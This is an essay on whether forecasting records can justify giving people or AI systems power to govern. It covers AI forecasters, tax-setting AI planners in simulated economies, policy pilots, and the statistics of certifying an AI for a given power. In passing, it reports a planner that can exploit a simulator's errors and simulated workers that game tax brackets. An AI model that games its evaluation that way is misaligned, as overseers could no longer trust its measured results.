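Mark Carney was governor of the Bank of England from 2013 to 2020 and became prime minister of Canada in 2025. Canadians could look up years of his votes and the Bank's forecasts, which is more than most new leaders can offer. But a central banker doesn't have to hold a party together or divide a budget between hospitals and the army. A voter who relies on a record like Carney's assumes that someone who is good at predicting the economy or advising on it will also govern well.

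### What a forecast leaves out

Good prediction is useful to a ruler. With a perfect forecaster, the minister with the port would have closed it only when a storm was really coming, which would have cut her expected cost from $10 million to $2 million (a 10% chance of paying $20 million). But someone who thought of moving the most valuable ships would have cut it to $7 million with the original forecast. A Brier score doesn't measure the ability to think of such options, because tournament organisers write the questions and forecasters only answer them.

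A forecaster also can't settle what the minister should want. She might predict that ending a farm subsidy will raise growth by 0.2 percentage points and close 3,000 farms, and two ministers who both believe her could still disagree about whether to end it. Carrying out a policy also takes different skills from forecasting. A good forecaster might have predicted that many winners of Oregon's health insurance lottery would never send in their forms, but getting them to do so is a job for an administrator.

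Rulers most need conditional forecasts, but even accurate ones can mislead them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election that the Democrats win because the economy is already bad. The forecast "If the Democrats win, the economy will probably be bad next year" is then correct, though the Democrats may have done no harm.

Suppose a banking crisis has a 20% chance of happening, and parliament would pass a rescue law in 90% of crises but only 10% of the time otherwise. The law always adds one point to growth, raising it from −4% to −3% in a crisis and from 2% to 3% without one. A perfect forecaster would predict growth of about −1.2% if the law passes and 1.8% if it doesn't, because a crisis is much more likely if the law passes. A minister who mistook this difference for the law's effect would think the law lowers growth by three points.

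*Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a customer guide from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, recommends one tool for asking what happens if the world turns out a certain way and another for asking about the customer's own choices. Answers about choices are hard to score because they depend on what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to get around this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

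### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomized trials also show what a treatment does, so they are a fair test of whether experts can predict it. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an online experiment in which people pressed keys under 15 incentives, some financial and some psychological. They asked the same questions of PhD students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample.

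In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the experts' average forecast came close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts made smaller errors than non-experts but were no better at ranking the 15 treatments.

For a minister choosing between policies, ranking them correctly usually matters more than estimating their effects accurately. Suppose policy A would create 7,000 jobs and policy B 9,000. An expert who predicts 10,000 for A and 8,000 for B is off by an average of 2,000 but recommends the wrong policy. Another who predicts 1,000 for A and 3,000 for B is off by an average of 6,000 but recommends the right one.

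Academic rank, citations and field did not correlate with accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope could use measures such as effort and ability on earlier questions to pick out non-experts who then beat the experts on other questions. Tetlock likewise found that a forecaster's past scores are a better guide than her credentials.

Pressing keys is very different from making public policy, though. DellaVigna and Pope later changed the participants and the task and got similar results, as Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes, but governments work in much messier conditions. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials of "nudges", such as reworded letters, with 126 trials run by two American units that design nudges for government. The published nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the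 units' nudges by 1.4. An adviser who relied on the published trials would have expected an effect about six times too large. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to journals favouring striking results.

### Rare and extreme events

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, has a more basic objection to forecasting tournaments. Most of their questions ask whether something will happen, but the harm from a war or an epidemic depends on how large it becomes. Suppose two diseases each have a 5% chance of killing more than 10,000 people. Beyond that point, the chance that the toll exceeds *x* shrinks in proportion to 1/*x^α*, where a smaller *α* means that huge tolls are more common. The average toll of the outbreaks that pass 10,000 is then

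*10,000 × α / (α − 1)*

If *α* is 2 for one disease and 1.1 for the other, the average death tolls are 20,000 and 110,000. A forecaster who gives 5% for both is right but misses this difference, which is the one that matters.

Tournament scores also barely distinguish good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, someone who calls it impossible has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, and someone who gives the correct 1% has 0.0099. Nobody could tell them apart from a lifetime of yearly forecasts unless the catastrophe happened.

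Taleb and Tetlock acknowledged the gap between yes-or-no predictions and real exposure to harm in a joint 2013 paper, but they later disagreed about its implications. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to Taleb that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, which required questions whose answers would soon be known, and never to measure the size of catastrophes. In their view, Taleb accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one disaster, while they try to catch as many events as possible with few false alarms. They also asked how Taleb could justify costly precautions without estimating the probability of disaster himself. But they conceded that it is unclear how much their methods improve forecasts of rare, high-impact events.

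Tetlock is right that precaution needs probabilities, since a government can't prepare for everything. Taleb is right about the limits of what a score can prove. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only the 38 near-term questions settled by mid-2025, on which the two groups did about equally well. Many of the others will take decades to settle, and a forecast of human extinction could never be scored if it came true.

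### Voting on values, betting on policies

There is still a stronger case for judging would-be rulers by their forecasting skill than by most other evidence. Anyone can score forecasts, and the skill is hard to fake as long as someone else writes the questions. It also persists over time. The forecasting platform Metaculus picks its professional forecasters, or Pros, largely for their past accuracy. When it ranked ten of them individually against AI systems in spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places.

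In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes a way to use this skill without putting forecasters in charge. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would determine which policies are adopted to raise it. Suppose an asset pays $1 for each point the welfare index reaches in ten years, and people trade it in two markets. Trades in the first market stand only if a proposed policy becomes law, and trades in the second stand only if it doesn't. If the price is $62 in the first market and $58 in the second, traders expect the policy to add four points to the index, so it becomes law.

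This divides the work sensibly, because voters need no expertise to decide what they want, and traders who know nothing lose money. The problem with the bank rescue is also smaller if prices decide which laws pass, because politicians may be reacting to news that traders haven't heard. But someone would still have to invent the policies, and officials would have to carry them out. If one welfare index decided every law, Campbell's law would also apply strongly to it, and each interest group would fight over its definition.

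### AI forecasters in 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of Brent crude over about four months, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner.

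The cup's entrants aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, and the cup doesn't test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, called FutureEval. In the spring of 2026, ten Pros answered 99 questions that AI systems ("bots") also answered, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

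*100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for it)*

so zero means a draw. The table gives the scores reported by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and converts each into the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome to which the Pros gave 70%.

| Season | Bots' score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
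| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer, though only six of the top ten. Using more bots didn't help either, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

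Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) designed it to generate new questions continually, so that no AI could have seen the answers in training. Tests on past questions are less reliable because the answers can leak. For that reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier studies, treated papers that claimed parity with top humans as unreliable. Superforecasters were ahead on ForecastBench in 2024, but in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between them and several AI systems.

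But the superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for questions they never saw. Good Judgment also objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion that makes teams more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its adjustment grows less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts.

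It is also unclear how much the AIs work out for themselves. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and most entrants can see the price there. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying it. The leading AI and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price, and the superforecasters had seen it too.

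A government deciding on a new pension law usually has no market price. An AI that mostly repeats the market, like Goldman's blind follower, adds little to what the government could already find out, and its record is weak evidence of how it would do where there is no market. The Pros' results in FutureEval are therefore better evidence of parity between AI and human forecasters than ForecastBench's results are, at least for questions that resolve within a few months.

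Other kinds of question are harder for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions about a year before, and that experts at the institute still think they trail the best superforecasters. Both AI and human forecasters have kept underestimating progress in AI, perhaps because past frequencies are a poor starting point when a field is changing quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as an open question whether AI systems would stay well calibrated on vaguer questions about the distant future, which are a large part of what governments face.

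Good probabilities don't guarantee good decisions. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the football World Cup and logged their reasoning. In 24% of bets, the agent acted against the outcome its own reasoning most supported. By the company's calculation, 68% of the agents would have made more money by sizing their bets to match their own probabilities. This is a press release about football betting, but it separates the skill of estimating probabilities from the skill of acting on them, which a forecasting score does not.

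### From adviser to ruler

AI forecasters already work as advisers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, one of the companies that build them, has worked for the British government. If AI forecasters give good advice for some years, someone will suggest letting them make the decisions. Human advisers with good records raise the same question of whether to give them power, and the best evidence on such promotions comes from business.

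In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Benson, Li and Shue studied sales workers at 131 firms. The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people for doing their present job well until they reach one they do badly. The firms tended to promote their best salespeople, although other information they had, such as how much a worker collaborated with colleagues, better predicted who would manage well. In an early version of the paper, a doubling of a manager's sales before promotion was associated with a fall of about 7.5% in her subordinates' sales.

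The way firms chose managers could explain this, even if selling doesn't make people bad managers. A mediocre seller probably needed other strengths to win promotion, while a star could get it on sales alone, so the stars who became managers had fewer of those strengths on average. A country that picked its leaders from its best forecasters could make the same mistake. The firms may still have had a good reason for promoting their best sellers, since the hope of promotion makes people sell harder.

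Evidence about heads of government is less direct, because researchers have mostly measured education rather than success as an adviser. In *Do Educated Leaders Matter?*, Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2011) studied more than 1,000 leaders between 1875 and 2004, using deaths in office as Jones and Olken had, and concluded that growth was higher under more educated leaders. Carnes and Lupu (2016) disputed this in *What Good Is a College Degree?* They found that leaders with degrees did not govern more prosperous nations, and that politicians with degrees passed no more bills and were no less likely to be corrupt. One leader's effect on growth is so hard to detect that these studies could easily miss a modest benefit of education, but they offer little support for choosing rulers for their learning.

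Mario Draghi's career shows how different governing can be from a policy job, even for someone who did that job very well. As president of the European Central Bank, he promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and many economists credit him with calming the crisis. He became prime minister of Italy in February 2021 and resigned in July 2022, after three parties in his coalition refused to back him in a confidence vote. No parliament could have removed him from the central bank. One case proves little, and he may have governed well, but his work at the bank had not tested whether he could keep a coalition together.

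An adviser's record also makes her judgment look better than it is, because other people have already rejected much of her bad advice. Suppose she makes 100 proposals, of which 50 are sound and 50 are flawed. The cabinet approves 35 of the sound ones and 5 of the flawed ones. Of the 40 approved policies, 35 succeed, so her success rate is 87.5%. If she took over and carried out everything she proposed, it would be 50%. She might check her own ideas more carefully once nobody else did, so the real rate could be somewhere in between, but her record doesn't show where.

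Gaining power also changes an adviser's incentives and who can correct her. A minister can dismiss her for misleading him, so she has a reason to be accurate. Once she rules, she appoints the ministers, and her staff have a reason to tell her what she wants to hear. She may also gain control over the statistics voters use to judge her.

If a cabinet has rejected 60 of an adviser's proposals, a careful judge would ask to see them, along with the cabinet's reasons, before promoting her. These would show how often other people had to stop her. Some of the proposals may have been tried in other countries, where the judge could check the results. For the rest, the judge would have only the cabinet's untested opinion that they would have failed.

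## Testing AI policymakers in simulated economies

If a judge could carry out the adviser's 60 rejected proposals in a simulated country, she would not have to rely on the cabinet's opinion of them. She could run the simulation with and without each policy to see what difference it made there. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, makes this kind of comparison by splitting one simulated history into branches and changing the policy in one of them.

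She can also repeat the run as often as her budget allows. Yearly noise of 5 points moves the average growth of a single eight-year presidency by about 1.8 points (5/√8), which is largely why President X's effect was so hard to detect. Over a thousand simulated presidencies, the same noise moves the average by less than 0.06 points.

Both advantages matter for AI systems because no country is likely to put an AI in charge just to test it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a simulated society in which researchers have studied universal basic income and hurricanes, which they could hardly impose on a real population.

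### The AI Economist

The best-known experiment of this kind, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), is about income tax. It simulates a small grid world where four workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses that earn them more coins. Each worker is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error. Its reward rises with the coins it has, by less for each extra coin, and falls with the labour it does. The workers differ in building skill, which determines how much they earn from a house. Without being told to, the less skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled one learned to buy them and build.

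Another neural network, the planner, sets the taxes. A run lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner sees what workers own and earn but not how skilled they are. It learns to maximise

*equality × productivity*

where productivity is total income and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same. Compared with having no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, which raised the product by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31).

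The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. Whenever the planner changes a tax rate, the workers' best behaviour changes, and once they adapt, the planner's earlier experience is out of date. A worker that meets very high taxes early on may learn that work is never worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first. They then introduced the planner with a ceiling on its rates that rose gradually from 10% to 100%, and rewarded it for some randomness in its choices so that it would try many tax schedules before settling on one.

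They compared the planner with no taxes, with American federal rates and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

*tax rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)*

Here *G* is the weight the government gives to people earning more than *z*, and *α* depends on how many people earn about *z* compared with how many earn more. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. If *G* is 0.25 and *α* is 1.5, the formula gives a rate of about 36% when the elasticity is 0.87 and about 14% when it is 3.

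The table shows how much better the planner did than the formula. The last four rows come from a revised version of the paper (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which also used a second measure, the workers' average utility weighted toward lower earners.

| Version | Workers | What the planner maximised | Gain over Saez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2021 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 12% |
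| 2021 | 10 | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2021 | 4 | Weighted utility | 8% |
| 2021 | 10 | Weighted utility | 2% |

The planner seems to have done better mainly because it took trade between workers into account. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, only the most skilled worker earned enough to pay the second-highest rate, but when that rate rose, this worker bought fewer materials and the two least skilled workers earned less. An ordinary statistical estimate put the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax rates, at 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. The 2021 version used that best value in the formula, which may be why the planner's gain over it was smaller than in 2020.

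In a much simpler economy without trade, where Saez's formula gives the best possible taxes, the planner learned to set almost the same ones. This is good evidence that the learning method works. It is less clear what the gains in the more complex simulation mean for a real country, especially as they were smaller with ten workers than with four.

### The test with paid players

Zheng and colleagues also tested the taxes on people. In the 2020 version, they recruited Americans online to play the game in groups of four, for $5 plus a bonus that depended on their results. The groups played five-minute rounds under each of the four tax systems in random order. For the AI's taxes, the researchers used a schedule that the planner had found earlier, without retraining the planner for human players.

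The AI's tax schedule did significantly better than no taxes on the product of equality and productivity, but only about as well as Saez's formula. It beat all the alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. So a schedule learned from simulated workers still worked reasonably well with people, even though they behaved quite differently. For example, some players blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

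But the test was easier than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues removed trading because they couldn't make it simple enough for the players. Trade was much of the reason the planner had beaten the formula. They also cut the income brackets to a third of their size, because people earned less than the simulated workers, and dropped 14 of the 125 rounds for low output, which they attributed to problems such as bad connections. The players had no savings, families or accountants. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues called their results "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

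### Language models as citizens and governments

In newer simulations, language models play the people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hundred workers with opinions, and with incomes, ages and jobs drawn from American census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and another copy of the model, the planner, adjusts the tax rates. The workers need time to adapt before the planner can learn from a change. The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare with 8 steps between changes, and 90% with 128 steps.

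The planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% compared with current American rates, while a tuned version of Saez's taxes raised it by 114%. Saez's taxes did better in both of the paper's direct comparisons, although its abstract claims an improvement on Saez. They had an advantage because Karten and colleagues began tuning them from the planner's solution. *TaxAgent* (2025), which also uses a language model to set taxes, reports the opposite ranking, so the ranking may depend on the simulator.

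A gain of 93% from changing tax rates is also suspiciously large. Karten and colleagues penalised workers who were dissatisfied with their taxes, and set the penalty so that being one bracket out of line would halve a worker's utility. Removing that penalty doubles utility, so much of the 93% may come from the size of the penalty they chose. They also used one small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about how well today's best models would set taxes.

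Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, made a language model the mayor of a simulated city of a million people. Each week it read the latest case counts, forecast the next week's and set business restrictions from 0 to 100%. Full restrictions cut transmission by 80%. Early in the epidemic, each infected person infects two others if there are no restrictions, so the epidemic shrinks only if restrictions are above 62.5% (2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.625) = 1).

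In some runs the mayor also received a paragraph explaining how infections multiply and how restrictions slow them. In the version of the city where residents took no precautions, this cut the year's cases by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten mayors raised cases by about a third when they lacked the paragraph and roughly halved cases when they had it. Averaging can make a policy fail if it has to pass a threshold to work, even though averaging usually improves forecasts. If eight mayors choose 70% and two lift all restrictions, the average is 56% and the epidemic grows.

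Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan conclude that the paragraph improved the mayor's decisions. But they measured only cases, forecasting errors and the fall in transmission. A mayor who closed the whole city for a year would have had the fewest cases, and none of the three measures includes the cost of closing businesses, although the mayor was told to consider the economy as well as health.

Other researchers have tested whether language models make believable citizens. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a lakeside district in Nepal where 100 language-model agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly changed, and owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of their menu items. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen residents,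 who spent 3–4% of it. Real households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

A government that tested a cash handout in this town would be badly misled. If everyone spends 40% of any extra money they receive, a handout of 100 rupees leads to about 67 rupees of spending as the money changes hands (40 + 16 + 6.4 and so on). If they spend 4%, it leads to about 4 rupees.

When Regmi and colleagues changed the language model that simulated the residents, every outcome they measured changed. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes a similar result from a startup that ran five simulated societies, each on a different model. One society died out within four days. An AI policymaker could therefore pass in one simulated country and fail in another, depending on which model simulates the citizens.

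### Whether the results would carry over

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist avoids this problem because its workers learn new responses to each set of taxes. The workers found a way to avoid tax that nobody had programmed and that a formula with a fixed elasticity would have missed. They alternated years of high and low income so that more of their earnings fell in brackets with low rates.

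But they could only choose from the actions the designers had given them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on the agents having no other responses. A real builder could also emigrate, work for cash or vote against the government. Language models have read about all of these responses, but they may ignore even the options they have. In the Nepalese town, the residents changed a price only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions.

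A planner can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a thousand tax schedules are equally good, but the simulator's estimate of each is off by about 3% in a random direction. The planner will choose the schedule that looks best, which will seem about 10% better than average. Researchers can guard against this by testing the chosen policy in a second simulator with different assumptions, or with human participants. Zheng and colleagues found that some versions of their planner carried over to human players less well than others.

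The choice of goal also affects the results. A planner that maximises equality times productivity will accept a 10% fall in output for any rise in equality of more than about 11%, which many voters would refuse. Zheng and colleagues rightly reply that their method works with any goal, but in their own results the goal often changed which taxes did better. Saez's taxes always scored higher than the federal rates on weighted utility but often scored lower on equality times productivity. The designer of a simulator does have to write the goal down, which voters rarely do. Designers may also decide what citizens want. *SimCity* (2025) instructs its simulated citizens to seek a greater variety of products, more money and a stable job and home, so a policy that gave them more free time might seem worthless.

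Most simulations leave out rare shocks such as wars and banking collapses. Designers who add them have to guess how people would react. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), researchers built simulations with emergency planners, who found them useful only when they could check the results against something they already knew. The planners doubted they could check a simulation of how people communicate in an emergency, because they couldn't get the data, and welcomed a proposal to observe a graduation ceremony instead. Simulators are therefore hardest to check on the extraordinary events that governments most need help with.

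### Predicting real trials in advance

A simulator would be much more credible if it had repeatedly predicted the results of real policy trials before anyone knew them. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that ordinary tests of accuracy don't work for policy simulations, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. But predictions of randomized trials avoid this problem.

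Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues have already tried something similar with survey experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, they had the language model GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would in 70 experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 can't have read.

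The same paper reports low correlations for field experiments, which observe what people do in everyday life, and for differences between groups such as men and women. A tax reform is more like a field experiment than a survey. Correlation also doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size. A model that predicted exactly double every real effect would have a correlation of 1, but it could mislead a minister deciding whether a policy is worth its cost.

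Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built a system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, though it was less accurate on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data. If most published trials find that the treatment worked, always predicting success would also be fairly accurate.

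*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that how realistic a simulator's people seem is only weakly related to how accurately it predicts the effects of interventions. Making the simulated answers more realistic sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. For example, children with many books at home tend to do better at school, partly because their parents are better educated. A simulator could reproduce this pattern perfectly and still wrongly predict that handing out books would close the whole gap in school results.

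Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Karten and colleagues tested their simulated economies against real tax trials. *SocioVerse2* comes somewhat closer, because it models how China buys medicines and checks its simulation against the real results of several bidding rounds. But past results are an easier test than future ones, since designers can adjust a simulator until it fits known results. Oregon's health insurance lottery would have been a good test in 2008, but a language model that predicts its results today may have been trained on papers that report them.

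### Pilots and sandboxes

A government can also test an AI policymaker on a small scale in the real world. The safest way is to let officials make the decisions while the AI records what it would have done. This shows whether its forecasts come true and whether it recommends anything illegal or absurd, but not what its decisions would have caused.

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a new product on a limited number of real customers for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with looser rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one for financial firms in 2016. A city could similarly let an AI set parking charges on a few streets, with an official who can overrule it. The city would soon find out whether drivers can game the charges and whether its staff understand them. But a sandbox may have no comparison group, and streets whose residents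 volunteered may differ from the rest.

A large enough randomized pilot solves that problem. Suppose a city has 40 districts and lets the AI run a job-placement scheme in 20 chosen at random. If the share of people who find work typically varies by 5 points between districts, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 1.6 points between the two groups (5 × √(2/20)). The city could reliably detect a 5-point improvement but would often miss a 2-point improvement.

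| Test | What a good result supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated economy | The AI can find good policies under the simulator's assumptions | Whether those assumptions hold |
| Game with paid players | The policy works with people who respond in unplanned ways | How people behave when their livelihoods are at stake |
| Recording decisions only | The AI's forecasts are accurate and its advice is sensible | What its decisions would have caused |
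| Regulatory sandbox | The system works in practice and its faults can be corrected | Whether results are better than they would have been without it |
| Randomized pilot | The AI's decisions improved results in those places at that time | What would happen nationwide or in a crisis |

Small pilots, like Oregon's lottery, can mislead about what a policy would do on a larger scale. If one city raises taxes on high earners, some may move to the next town, but moving away would be harder if the whole country raised them. Shopkeepers may not bother to change their prices for a scheme that ends in six months. Simulators can include such effects, so pilots and simulators are most useful together. Before each pilot starts, the simulator's designers could publish its predictions, and the city could later check whether they were closer to the results than a simple rule such as "no effect". Several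 successes in a row would be a reason to trust the simulator on similar policies at a larger scale. After a failure, the designers could correct the simulator, but they would need a new pilot to find out whether the correction worked.

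## What it would take to certify an AI to govern on its record

An AI may have done well in simulated economies and small pilots, and may forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters, without ever having held power. A government that wants to give such an AI power has to decide what evidence would be enough. Certifying an AI means concluding, from evidence outsiders can check, that it is fit to hold a particular power. Nobody could certify an AI as fit to govern in general, because governing covers everything from setting parking charges to declaring war.

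### Defining the power and the test

Suppose a city wants an AI to pick the winning bids for school repairs. The city should first specify which decisions the AI would make, such as awarding contracts under €100,000 with at least two bidders. Good results on those contracts are weak evidence of how well the AI would choose a bid for a new metro line, where there are fewer bidders and far more money to be made by cheating.

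The city then has to define failure before the AI awards its first contract, because officials who write the definition afterwards can fit it to the results. An award might count as a failure if the winner did not meet the published conditions, or if an auditor who doesn't know whether a person or the AI made the choice finds a clearly better bid.

The city should also compare the AI with the commissions of officials who award the contracts now. It should choose the AI's contracts by lottery, because otherwise the AI may get the easy ones. If the commissions choose badly 4% of the time and the AI 3% of the time, the AI is an improvement, and rejecting it for being imperfect would keep the worse system in place.

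The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm each failure does and how many decisions the AI will make. At 5,000 awards a year, a 2% rate means 100 bad awards, which a city might accept if most of them waste only a few thousand euros. It would want a much lower limit, perhaps 0.1%, for paying a company that doesn't exist, and a single average failure rate could hide such cases.

### How many clean decisions are enough

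Finally, the city has to work out how many cases it needs. If an AI fails at a rate *p*, and each decision is independent of the others, its chance of getting through *n* decisions without a failure is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The usual way to put a ceiling on the failure rate is to find the rate *p* that would give a 5% chance of no failures in *n* cases. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. This ceiling, called the 95% upper limit, is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

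| Decisions without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An AI that has made ten large decisions without a mistake could, in the worst plausible case, still fail a quarter of the time. The best guess is lower. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would now put the chance of a failure on the next decision at 1 in 12, or about 8%. But the worst plausible case matters more for a power that can cause a disaster. Showing that an AI fails less than once in 1,000 decisions takes about 3,000 decisions without a mistake.

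A test that allows no failures also rejects good systems. About 150 awards without a failure would show that the failure rate is below 2%, but an AI with a true rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of achieving this. With 1,000 awards and up to 12 failures allowed, the standard of proof is unchanged and the same AI passes 79% of the time. The city should fix these numbers in advance. If the supplier can restart the test whenever it goes badly, nearly any AI will eventually pass.

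### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest precedent, because their makers also want permission for software to take decisions that can kill people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show they are safe. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

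Larger fleets have since shortened the wait. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, reported about 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, including about 31 million in the previous three months. At that pace it would reach 275 million around the end of 2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths on average over 127 million miles, with a 25% chance of none. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would therefore have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

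It also isn't obvious what would count as a spotless record. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone. A count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo would include this one, though the Waymo doesn't seem to have been at fault.

Waymo's case therefore rests mostly on lesser harms, which happen often enough to measure. In its own comparison with human drivers in the same cities, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes that injured anyone. That is strong evidence about injuries, and some evidence about deaths if the same mistakes cause both. A government could similarly count late payments or successful appeals, but it would have to assume that an AI that makes few small errors also makes few catastrophic ones.

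Driving is also much easier to certify than governing. Cars encounter millions of similar situations, and a crash is obvious immediately. A finance ministry writes one budget a year, and its mistakes may take a decade to appear.

### Why thousands of copies are not thousands of tests

A supplier can run 10,000 copies of an AI and collect 10,000 decisions in a day, but this is less of an advantage than it appears because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. If the model misreads a new kind of insurance certificate, every copy will misread it, but none will have failed if the test included no such certificate.

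Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if one copy's failure makes no other failure more likely and 1 if they all fail together. The number of independent decisions that *n* correlated ones are worth is roughly

*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 decisions are equivalent to about 99 independent ones (10,000/100.99). The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, rather than the 0.03% we would get by treating all 10,000 as independent. Running more copies hardly helps, since at this correlation even a million decisions are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones.

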